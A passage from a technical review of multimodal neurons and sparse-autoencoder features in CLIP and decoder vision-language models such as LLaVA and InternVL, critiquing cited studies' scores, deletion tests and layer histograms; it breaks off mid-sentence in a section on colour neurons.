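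If the distribution is bell-shaped, about 68 percent of the scores lie within one standard deviation of the mean, whatever the model has learned. That figure is the natural baseline for this rule, and Yan and colleagues report more for CLIP: 82.0 percent cross-modal, 14.4 percent image-dominant and 4.5 percent text-dominant. (The three figures add up to 100.9 percent, which is more than rounding can explain, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

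The excess over 68 percent means that the scores have a narrow peak and long tails, which a few extreme coordinates can produce. It is not evidence of better balance. For example, if the scores of 1,000 coordinates form a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03, adding 24 coordinates with a score of 0.9 more than doubles the standard deviation. This widens the band between the cutoffs and raises the cross-modal share from 68 to about 95 percent, although the original 1,000 scores are unchanged. Something similar may happen in CLIP, since a 2025 paper by Simon Schrodi and others, cited in the submitted draft of *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, traced the bias between modalities to a few embedding dimensions.

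The lean toward images needs the same caution. More coordinates lie far above the mean than far below it, so the distribution has a longer tail on the image side. But the mean itself could be above or below 0.5, and we would need to know it to say which modality drives the typical coordinate harder.

Yan and colleagues tried normalizing the embeddings before computing the score and found that it made little difference, which they attribute to normalization already present in CLIP's encoders. The rule's relative cutoffs may also explain this result. If image vectors were longer than text vectors by a constant factor, normalizing would move all the scores in the same direction and the cutoffs with them, so the classes would hardly change.

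### Balance without a shared concept

A balanced score does not establish that a coordinate is multimodal in the strict sense. Compare two invented coordinates on two pairs, a dog photograph with its caption and a car photograph with its caption:

| | Dog image | Dog caption | Car image | Car caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Coordinate B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

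Coordinate A responds more strongly to dogs in both images and text, while coordinate B responds more strongly to pictures of dogs and sentences about cars. They get the same score because averaging B's two shares, 0.75 and 0.25, hides the mismatch. Swapping the two captions turns A into B without changing the score, so using matched pairs has no benefit here. Correlating a coordinate's image values with its caption values across the pairs would distinguish A from B.

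Yan and colleagues picked two coordinates at random from each class and collected the images and captions that activated them most. The two cross-modal coordinates fit the strict definition fairly well. One responds to people doing things, with cricketers and a basketball coach among its captions, and the other to outdoor scenery. In the other classes, the images and captions agree less. One image-dominant coordinate has blue, watery scenes as its top images, but its captions mention snow and winter. One text-dominant coordinate has captions about couples embracing, while its top images mostly have the colour red in common. Six coordinates out of about a thousand are too few to estimate how often images and captions match.

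They also devised an automatic test. For each coordinate they took the 20 images that activated it most, embedded them with a separate vision model, and measured how much more alike they were than randomly chosen images. They did the same for captions with a separate text model. If the class names are apt, image-dominant coordinates should pick out more coherent sets of images than text-dominant ones do, and text-dominant coordinates should pick out more coherent sets of captions. In CLIP, both differences came out negative. By the relative gain in similarity they were −0.007 for images and −0.017 for captions. By a second measure, the proportion of comparisons in which the selected samples were more alike than the random ones, they were −0.007 and −0.069. Yan and colleagues read this as a sign that CLIP entangles the two modalities. A simpler reading is that in CLIP the score says little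 about which kind of content a coordinate represents. The differences are small enough that neither reading is secure. (The score does better on some variants of CLIP, whose results belong with the comparison of training recipes.)

An experiment with Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that uses a CLIP model, gives further reason to doubt the class names. Yan and colleagues gave it the prompt "Please draw an animal" and blended in part of the embedding of a horse picture, one class of coordinates at a time. The image-dominant coordinates carried over background and texture and, at higher weights, distorted the result. The text-dominant coordinates made the generated animal look more distinctly like a horse. Since the embedding came from a picture, the text-dominant coordinates must encode the concept for images too, and a count of only the cross-modal class would leave them out.

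### Deleting each class

The most direct validation of the score is a deletion test. Yan and colleagues used ViT-H/14, a large CLIP model trained on the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B. The model's output has 1,024 coordinates. They set all coordinates of one class to zero and used the rest as input to a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The classifier had to categorize images or texts sampled from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random coordinates for each class.

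With nothing deleted, accuracy was 77.6 percent on images and 71.3 percent on texts. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Class deleted | Coordinates | Images | Images, random deletion | Texts | Texts, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-dominant | 426 | −2.6 | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Text-dominant | 554 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Cross-modal | 44 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

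These changes are differences between the reported accuracies. Three of the changes that Yan and colleagues print for images do not match their accuracies: −2.1 for randomly deleting 426 coordinates, −1.0 for deleting the text-dominant class and −0.5 for deleting the cross-modal class. The correction matters most for the text-dominant class. According to the printed changes, deleting it harms image classification by a full point less than random deletion, but the accuracies give a difference of only 0.4 points.

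Deleting image-dominant coordinates hurts image classification more than deleting random coordinates does, and it hurts text classification less. Deleting text-dominant coordinates does the reverse. All four comparisons still match the prediction, which is some evidence that the score captures a real difference.

This evidence is modest, though. The gaps between the class and its random control are 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Yan and colleagues state in their appendix that they averaged five runs of each experiment and that the relative standard deviation of accuracy was below 3 percent. They say this when describing another experiment, but if it also applies here, the standard deviation could be as high as about 2.3 points (3 percent of 77.6 percent), which is larger than the gaps. The test is also insensitive, because removing more than half of all coordinates at random lowers accuracy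 by only 2 points. The embedding must therefore store much of its information redundantly.

The test has a more basic weakness for multimodal neurons, because it provides little evidence about them. Yan and colleagues conclude that the cross-modal coordinates show no particular tendency toward either modality. But a tendency would be hard to detect with only 44 such coordinates, since deleting 44 random ones changes accuracy by 0.3 points. Even a clear result would show only how useful the coordinates are for each task, and coordinate B in the earlier example could be useful for both.

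### Four percent or 82 percent

The 44 cross-modal coordinates in the deletion test are 4 percent of the total, but in the same paper's plot of the score distributions, 82 percent of CLIP's coordinates are cross-modal. Text-dominant coordinates outnumber image-dominant ones in the test but are the smallest class in the plot.

Part of the explanation is that the two results come from different models. The deletion test used ViT-H/14, while the plot used another model, which the appendix describes inconsistently. It calls the model OpenAI's ViT-B/32 "with ResNet50", but these are two different image encoders. It also gives the model 1,024 output dimensions, which fits OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP but not ViT-B/32, which has 512.

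A change of model cannot be the whole explanation, because no model could yield the counts in the deletion test under the published cutoffs. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the scores lies at least one standard deviation below the mean. For the mean to stay where it is, the remaining scores must lie above it by at least $\sigma q/(1-q)$ on average. The variance is then at least

$$q\,\sigma^2+(1-q)\left(\frac{\sigma q}{1-q}\right)^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

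But the variance is $\sigma^2$ by definition, so $q/(1-q)$ cannot exceed 1, and $q$ cannot exceed one half. The text-dominant class in the deletion test has 554 of 1,024 coordinates, or 54 percent, so the stated rule cannot have produced it from any set of numbers, including the signed scores of the first preprint.

Yan and colleagues must therefore have sorted the coordinates for this test by another rule, which they do not state. The band for the cross-modal class must have been very narrow. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a class of 44 would correspond to a band of about a twentieth of a standard deviation on either side of its centre, compared with one standard deviation under the published rule. A fixed band around an even split, such as 0.49 to 0.51, might produce a class this small, but that is a guess.

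So the deletion test supports a classification that the paper does not define, in which almost every coordinate belongs to one modality or the other. It does not directly support the classes in the plot, under which most of the test's image-dominant and text-dominant coordinates would probably be cross-modal.

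## Counting learned features instead of neurons

Counting neurons in CLIP's output assumes that a single coordinate is a sensible thing to classify. Many researchers doubt this, because one neuron can respond to several concepts. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a well-known neuron in Inception v1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. If CLIP's output works this way, a coordinate that responds equally to images and text may only be responding to one concept in images and a different one in captions.

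Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders on CLIP's embeddings to recover the directions, and then sort the resulting features by modality instead of the coordinates.

### From an embedding to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a finished model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, write the common TopK version as

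$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is an embedding. The encoder subtracts a learned centre $b_{\text{pre}}$ from it and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. With 4,096 features and $k=20$, for example, the autoencoder has to rebuild each 512-number embedding from at most 20 of the 4,096 directions.

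The same dictionary handles image and caption embeddings, so every feature has an average activation on each. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, define the modality score of feature $i$ as

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]}$$

A feature that activates only on images scores 1, one that activates only on text scores 0, and an even split scores 0.5. The pair-by-pair average used in the Modality Dominance Score would not work for sparse features, because they are zero on most pairs. Dividing one average by the other avoids this problem and gives little weight to inputs that barely activate the feature. Neither score measures whether the images and captions that activate a unit are about the same thing.

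### Most features respond to one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on four models: CLIP, Google's later dual encoders SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by generating its input piece by piece. They used 600,000 embeddings of the captioned photographs in COCO and an autoencoder variant called BatchTopK, which shares the limit on active features across a batch, so one embedding can use more features than another.

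In all four models, the modality scores cluster at 0 and 1. Some features score near 0.5, but most respond almost only to images or almost only to text. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its average activation, which they call its energy, the middle of the distribution nearly vanished. They describe almost all of the activation as belonging to single-modality features, but do not quantify the rest.

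How stable this result is depends on which features one compares. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features and a different random starting point. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible, and the average similarity of the paired directions was only 0.16. But for the 512 most active features, which account for about 99 percent of all activation, it was 0.92. These features stand for common content such as "red" or "two women". The remaining, unstable features include ones for rare content such as yaks, which one run may find and another may miss.

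The mixture of training data matters in the same way. Papadimitriou and colleagues tried seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. A dictionary trained mostly on images had more image features, but the most active features stayed much the same. A count that treats every feature equally therefore partly reflects the autoencoder's training data, while the weighted result is much less sensitive to that data.

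One might conclude that CLIP has a vocabulary for pictures and a separate one for words. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each feature's direction as a classifier that tries to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. For many features, the accuracy was close to chance, so the direction itself says little about modality even though the feature fires almost only on one. They explain this by the TopK step. Suppose a "horse" direction gives 0.20 on horse photographs and 0.15 on captions about horses, and the cutoff for the strongest features happens to be 0.18 for both. The feature is then active for the photographs and zero for the captions, although its direction picks up horses in both. (These numbers are invented.)

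A separate measure, the bridge score, links features across modalities. It multiplies how often an image feature and a text feature are active together on matching pairs by the similarity of their directions. For example, a visual feature for surfboards has high bridge scores with a group of caption features on related subjects. On this account, CLIP matches pictures with captions mainly through pairs of similar single-modality features, with little need for features that respond to both.

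### Two dictionaries for the same embeddings

The trouble with this account is that several dictionaries can fit the same embeddings equally well. Imagine a model in which every image embedding is a fixed image offset plus the directions of two concepts, out of 100 possible ones, and every caption embedding is a fixed text offset plus the same two directions. One dictionary has an entry for each concept and for each offset. Another has two entries per concept, an image version and a text version, with half of the offset folded into each. Both rebuild every embedding exactly:

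| | Shared concepts, separate offsets | Separate concepts per modality |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 102 | 200 |
| Active features per input | 3 | 2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of features that respond to both | 98% | 0% |

An autoencoder limited to two features per input must use separate features for images and text, even though the concepts in this hypothetical model are shared. Low reconstruction error does not show whether a model's concepts are shared, and requiring sparsity favours single-modality features.

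Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, add an assumption to choose between such dictionaries. If a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same average squared activation on images as on text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_k^2]$$

They call this squared quantity energy, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues use the word for the plain average. To encourage such features, they add a term to the autoencoder's loss:

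$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} z^{\text{img}}_j\cdot z^{\text{txt}}_j$$

The sum runs over the $b$ matching image-caption pairs in a batch, with each list of activations rescaled to length one. The added term rewards the autoencoder for using the same features, in the same proportions, for an image and its caption. This is stricter than requiring equal energy, because a feature that fired on dog pictures and on sentences about cars could satisfy the equal-energy equation but would earn no reward from matching pairs. The weight $\beta$ has to be small. For CLIP, values above 0.001 produced useless features that were always on, and values below about 0.0001 had almost no effect.

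Dhimoïla and colleagues first tried this aligned autoencoder on artificial data for which they knew the right dictionary. They generated pairs of vectors whose similarities resemble those of CLIP embeddings. In one data set, the image and text versions of each concept pointed in clearly different directions, so there was nothing shared to find. In the other, the two versions were practically identical. They compared the aligned autoencoder with one that lacked the added term and was otherwise the same:

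| Data | Autoencoder | Distance from true features | Match of activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared features | Plain | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| No shared features | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Shared features | Plain | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Shared features | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |

A lower distance and a higher match are better. The added term did not make the autoencoder produce shared features where none existed, which was the main danger. Where shared features did exist, the plain autoencoder split them into false single-modality features, even though it explained at least 99 percent of the variance. This is good evidence that a plain dictionary can look mostly unimodal when the underlying concepts are shared. The evidence that the aligned autoencoder finds the right features is weaker, because a match of 0.52 is far from perfect and the data were built to fit the assumption.

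### What shared features carry in real models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six dual encoders: two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP, the same two sizes of OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation), SigLIP and SigLIP2. The dictionaries had eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, with 20 active per input. They classed a feature as bimodal, meaning active in both modalities, if images supplied between 5 and 95 percent of its energy. This rule is generous, because a feature that fires equally often on both but four times as strongly on images still counts as bimodal. Such a feature gets 0.80 on the score of Papadimitriou and colleagues and 0.94 when activations are squared. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that changing the cutoff makes little difference, because most scores lie close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

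With the aligned autoencoder, most features were bimodal and had moderate energy, while a handful of single-modality features had very high energy. The bimodal features tended to represent colours, objects and actions. The single-modality ones responded to things such as badly cropped pictures or, in text, lists of names. To test what each group does, Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted the single-modality features and rebuilt the embeddings from the rest. In the next table, the alignment ratio compares the bridge scores of pairs that include a bimodal feature with those of pairs that do not. Gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Recall is the proportion of items whose true partner is the closest match in a batch of 256 pairs.

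| Model | Alignment ratio, plain | Alignment ratio, aligned | Gap before deletion | Gap after | Recall before deletion | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.882 | 0.760 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.909 | 0.891 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.952 | 0.933 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
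| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that bimodal features carry the entire signal that links images to text, and that single-modality features fully explain the modality gap. The deletion test supports most of this for four of the models, where the gap almost closes and recall falls by less than two points. It does not support "entire" for the small CLIP model, which loses 12 points. SigLIP2 is a poor test case because it matches few pairs on these data even with its original embeddings (0.36). They also report that the alignment ratio rises more than tenfold across models, but it does so only in CLIP ViT-B/32 and grows 1.6 to 3.9 times in the other five. The ratio also favors bimodal features, because it counts a pair as bimodal even if only one of its members is.

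The explanation of the gap also needs a qualification, because the high-energy single-modality features are nearly copies of one another. The text features have an average similarity of 0.96, never fire together, and in total are active on 46 percent of inputs. About half of all inputs are texts, so almost every caption activates exactly one of these features, and together they act as a single fixed text offset.

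Subtracting each modality's average from its embeddings removes such an offset without an autoencoder. Dhimoïla and colleagues tried this as a baseline. For the small CLIP model, it reduced the distance between the averages to 0.01 and raised recall slightly, to 0.898. But a broader measure of the difference between the two distributions stayed near 0.68, whereas deleting the single-modality features lowered it to 0.36. The offset therefore accounts for the distance between the averages, and the weaker single-modality features account for part of the remaining difference.

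They also used the shared features to edit embeddings. Adding the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photograph gives a vector that contains the text offset and resembles no real image. Adding only the bimodal part of the sentence gave vectors closer to real image embeddings in all six models. On a fashion retrieval task, this raised recall by at most two points, so the shared part of the sentence carried nearly all the useful information.

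### Dictionaries trained on images or on text

Another way to look for a common vocabulary is to train a dictionary on one modality and try it on the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues did so with a hierarchical autoencoder for CLIP ViT-L/14. During training, it rebuilds each embedding several times, first from the 64 strongest features, then from progressively more, up to all 6,144, and the loss adds up the errors. The strongest features therefore have to capture the coarse content on their own. These are the percentages of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain, for the version that weights all the errors equally:

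| Training data | Error on captions | Error on images |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Captions | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Each dictionary did best on the modality it was trained on, and the caption-trained one transferred somewhat better to the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend training on text when an application needs both modalities. However, the difference is small compared with the variation between inputs, which has a standard deviation of 2.7 points for the image-trained dictionary on captions and 1.3 points for the caption-trained one on images.

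The low errors across modalities in this experiment don't show that the same features serve both. The image-trained dictionary left about 75 percent of its features at zero on captions, so roughly 1,500 were active, about twice as many as the embedding has dimensions. With that many directions available, an autoencoder can rebuild a caption from features unrelated to its content. Zaigrajew and colleagues also subtracted each modality's average before training, so neither dictionary had to represent the offset between images and text.

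Individual features provide better evidence. One feature in a version that emphasizes sparsity has smiling faces among its top images and "portrait of a smiling boy" among its top captions, so it meets the strict definition of a multimodal unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues give further examples but don't report how many features pass such a check.

### Does "mostly unimodal" describe CLIP or the dictionary?

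The best evidence on this question is in an appendix by Dhimoïla and colleagues, who trained six kinds of autoencoder on the same CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings at two settings and computed the alignment ratio for each. A ratio below 1 means that pairs of single-modality features account for most of the match between images and captions, as Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed. A ratio above 1 means that bimodal features are involved in most of it.

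| Autoencoder | 4,096 features, 20 active | 32,768 features, 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit (plain) | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit (aligned) | 4.23 | 2.69 |

Every cell uses the same CLIP model, yet the ratio ranges from 0.33 to 4.23. At the smaller setting, four of the five designs without the added term give a ratio below 1. At the larger setting, all five exceed 1, and ordinary BatchTopK does as well as the aligned autoencoder. The main comparison uses matching pursuit as its plain design, which has the lowest ratio at both settings, so the benefit of alignment looks larger than it would against TopK. On the deletion test at the smaller setting, ordinary TopK did better than the aligned autoencoder, losing 0.05 of recall instead of 0.12, but it rebuilt the embeddings less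 accurately.

The proportion of features that respond to one modality is largely a property of the dictionary, since it changes with the design, the number of features and the mix of training data. On artificial data, a plain autoencoder can split shared concepts in two. The proportion of activation in single-modality features is better evidence about CLIP, because the offset between images and captions exists before any autoencoder is trained, and a dictionary needs a large activation on nearly every input to reconstruct it. Papadimitriou and colleagues do not mention centring each modality separately, so their autoencoders may have had to reconstruct this offset. That would explain much of their weighted result without implying that CLIP lacks shared concepts. Sparse CLIP builds sparsity into CLIP's own training and has mostly multimodal features, which also suggests that sparse units need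 not be unimodal.

The aligned autoencoder doesn't give a neutral count either, since its loss rewards shared features. Better evidence for shared concepts in CLIP is that the embeddings still match after everything else is deleted. This evidence is limited because Dhimoïla and colleagues tested rebuilt embeddings, and rebuilding had already lowered the small CLIP model's recall from 0.97 to 0.88.

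### The 2026 dispute over neurons

The case for dictionaries rests on the premise that neurons mix unrelated concepts, which researchers began to contest more widely in 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its own evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that this also explains why it fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, treated as separate units) have one main job and 7 percent have two related ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70 percent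 of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older language model GPT-2 XL. His 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7 percent of that model's neurons.

Others reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In November, Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

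Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

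Most of this evidence comes from language models, and the cat-and-car neuron belongs to an image classifier trained without captions. If Cammarata is right about networks in general, researchers have more reason to count the MLP neurons inside CLIP's encoders directly. The argument applies less clearly to CLIP's output coordinates. A nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, whereas CLIP's outputs come from a linear map, and the contrastive loss uses only their dot products. Rotating the image and caption outputs together would therefore leave every similarity unchanged but give each coordinate a new mixture of meanings.

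The Modality Dominance Score merges the positive and negative sides of an output coordinate, which may represent different things. Cammarata's separation of poles suggests that scoring each side separately would improve the count. Nanda's objection about loose definitions also applies to any such count. Cammarata describes a language neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". A neuron in a vision-language model might develop similarly, with photographs activating its main meaning and words activating only an offshoot of it. By a loose standard, the neuron would have one main function, even though it didn't respond to the same concept in both modalities.

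## Where multimodal neurons sit in network depth

In decoder-based models, the same MLP neurons process image and text tokens, so researchers can count multimodal neurons directly inside the network. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Jiaqi Xu and colleagues classified every MLP neuron in the language models of LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5 and found that the clearest multimodal neurons are most common in the high layers. Other researchers have placed the point where images and text meet anywhere from the first layer to the last, often with methods that do not examine neurons.

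### A census of two language models

Xu and colleagues ran each model on 23,000 images with detailed written descriptions. For each neuron, they kept the 50 image-text pairs that activated it most and scaled its activations so that its maximum is 10 and negative values become 0. They count a neuron as active on an image if its activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, and as active on a text if its activation exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens. A pair is visual if the neuron is active only on the image, text if it is active only on the text, multimodal if it is active on both and unknown if it is active on neither. The neuron's class probabilities are the proportions of these four kinds among its 50 pairs.

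Suppose a neuron passes both thresholds on 41 pairs, only the text threshold on 6 and neither on 3. Its probabilities are 0.82 for multimodal, 0.12 for text and 0.06 for unknown. The table gives the percentage of neurons with a probability above 0.8 for each class:

| Class | LLaVA 1.5 (352,256 neurons) | InternVL 2.5 (458,752 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
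| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No class above 0.8 | 69.2% | 69.5% |

Most neurons in both models are mixed cases, so the multimodal share depends heavily on the cutoff. Xu and colleagues also assigned each neuron to its most probable class. In LLaVA, text was the largest class and the other three were about equal, which puts the multimodal share below a quarter, compared with 5.5 percent under the cutoff. InternVL had more visual neurons and fewer text neurons than LLaVA, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its developers' emphasis on visual data.

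The rule is closer to the strict definition of a multimodal neuron than the Modality Dominance Score is, because the neuron has to respond to both an image and that image's description. It can still misclassify neurons, since one that fires on benches in the picture and on the word "standing" in the description would qualify. Xu and colleagues looked at many neurons and report that the image and text concepts usually match, as in the neurons they found for doughnuts and neckties.

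In an additional automatic check, GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence explanation of what each neuron responds to. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on text tokens, and Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines described objects in pictures, used it to predict activation on image tokens. For 800 multimodal neurons in LLaVA, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.235, compared with 0.175 when GPT-4o had seen randomly chosen samples. The gain is small, and because the score averages the image and text correlations, a neuron's score could come mostly from one of them. The check therefore gives only weak support to the claim that one concept explains a neuron's activations on both images and text.

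Xu and colleagues suggest that neurons in the unknown class may be redundant. But a neuron that fires strongly on exactly one token per description would also be classed as unknown, because the text threshold requires at least three. When the researchers removed the 14.6 percent of LLaVA's neurons with an unknown probability of at least 0.6, accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6 to 58.9 percent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.3 percent, so the unknown neurons matter less than average but still contribute substantially.

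### Position and share in the layer histograms

Xu and colleagues took the 10,000 neurons with the highest probability in each class, about 3 percent of LLaVA's total, and counted them per layer. Visual and text neurons were common in the early and middle layers and rare in the high ones, while multimodal neurons were more common in the high layers. The pattern was the same in InternVL. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model first processes each modality separately and then reasons over both. The multimodal neurons that Pan and colleagues identified also clustered in the higher layers, although their score favours neurons in later layers by design.

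Each histogram contains 10,000 neurons, so it shows how a class is distributed across layers but not how large the class is. LLaVA has about 50,000 text neurons with a probability above 0.8 and about 19,400 multimodal ones, so each selected text neuron represents about five neurons and each selected multimodal neuron about two. If a high layer contained 600 of the selected multimodal neurons and 300 of the selected text neurons (invented numbers), and the rest of each class followed the same distribution, the layer would have about 1,160 multimodal neurons and 1,500 text neurons. It would have more text neurons than multimodal ones, even though the text bar would be half as high.

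The comparison between layers within one class is sound because every layer has 11,008 neurons, but it covers only the most clear-cut cases. With 50 samples, a probability can take only 51 values, so thousands of neurons must tie near the cutoff for text neurons, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them. If the software kept tied neurons in their original order, early layers would be overrepresented. This could exaggerate the early peak of the text class, but it could not produce the late peak of the multimodal class.

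A harder problem is that the text always came together with its image. In a language model, attention can copy information from image tokens to the text tokens that follow them, so a neuron that fires on the word "doughnuts" in a description may be responding to the word or to image content copied to that position. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that, in the model it examines, the vectors of image tokens hardly change from layer to layer, while those of text tokens change sharply at certain layers. Inserting early image vectors into the late layers left the output almost the same. If late layers mostly update text tokens that have collected image content, some of the neurons classed as multimodal there could be visual neurons responding to that content.

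Running the model on text alone would separate the two cases. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, use separate text-only and visual test sets, although their aim is to keep language models from losing language skills when they learn to process images. They score each neuron by multiplying the size of its output vector by its typical activation on a test set. In every layer, they take the smallest group of neurons that accounts for 80 percent of the total score on text, and do the same for images. Neurons in both groups count as shared.

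This gives a share for each layer, which the histograms of Xu and colleagues cannot. But a coverage of 80 percent can make the groups large, and large groups overlap by chance. If each group contained 60 percent of a layer's neurons, 36 percent of the layer's neurons would be in both even if the groups were unrelated. Jin and colleagues report that the balance between images and text varies substantially from layer to layer. Their classes are also useful in training. Ordinary visual training lowered a Qwen3 model's average score on 11 language benchmarks from 49.0 to 43.9, while freezing the text neurons and restraining the shared ones kept it at 49.1.

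### Token counts and ranking rules

If a neuron counts as active on an input whenever it fires on at least one token, even a neuron that fires at random on 1 percent of all tokens would look visual, because images have many more tokens than captions. Such a neuron would fire at least once in 92 percent of images with 256 tokens, the number Gemma 3 uses, but in only 11 percent of captions with 12 tokens. In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) point out that video creates an even greater imbalance, so they compute a neuron's importance separately within each modality's tokens.

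Huang and colleagues use five measures of a neuron's importance. Two are the fraction of tokens on which the neuron is active and its average activation, both of which divide by the number of tokens. Two others weight the activations by attention. The fifth is the maximum activation, which still depends on the number of tokens, since the largest of 256 values tends to exceed the largest of 12. The maximum was the most effective single measure. When they used it to choose which 2 percent of neurons to switch off in Qwen2-VL, a decoder-based model, accuracy fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.66. When they used the fraction of active tokens, accuracy never fell below 0.88. Combining the average and maximum lowered it to 0.17.

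Such large drops do not show that the neurons belong to a particular modality. Lu and colleagues destroyed LLaVA's output by masking five units chosen for their large activations, and a search for neurons with high maximum activations may find such units. Huang and colleagues rank neurons separately for images, text, video and special marker tokens, so a neuron they call "modality-specific" can appear on several lists.

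Most of the single-modality neurons they found in Qwen2-VL are in the lower layers, with a small group in the final ones. They conclude that the modalities converge mainly in the lower layers. Xu and colleagues also found single-modality neurons in the lower layers of their models, but concluded that the modalities converge later. Both conclusions are compatible with these distributions, which show where specialized processing happens but not whether shared processing happens in the same layers.

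Different ranking rules can also give opposite results for the same model. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) selects the 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons that contribute most when LLaVA 1.5 gets a text-only, image or combined input. Its modality-specific neurons lie mostly in the deeper layers, whereas Xu and colleagues found visual and text neurons in the early and middle layers of the same 7-billion-parameter model. InstructBLIP's visual neurons lie in shallower layers. The paper attributes this to architecture, since InstructBLIP passes the image through an additional module, the Q-Former, while LLaVA projects it directly into the language model. That may be right, but the paper tests it only by comparing models that also differ in other ways. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) ranks neurons by their importance for particular tasks and finds the top 1 percent mainly in layers 10 to 20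 and above layer 25. Neurons that activate strongly and neurons that matter for the answer are different groups and may sit at different depths.

### Colour neurons in CLIP's earlier layers

The depth of multimodal neurons also depends on the kind of concept they respond to. Goh and colleagues found multimodal units that responded to people, places and emotions in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP image encoder. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) studied a simpler concept, colour, in every block of a ResNet image encoder. They generated 495,000 images of colour names in coloured letters on coloured backgrounds. The named colour, the letter colour and the background colour were always different from one another, so the word "red" never appeared in red or on red.

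For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it most and calculated the share of the total activation that came from pictures with a given colour label $c$:

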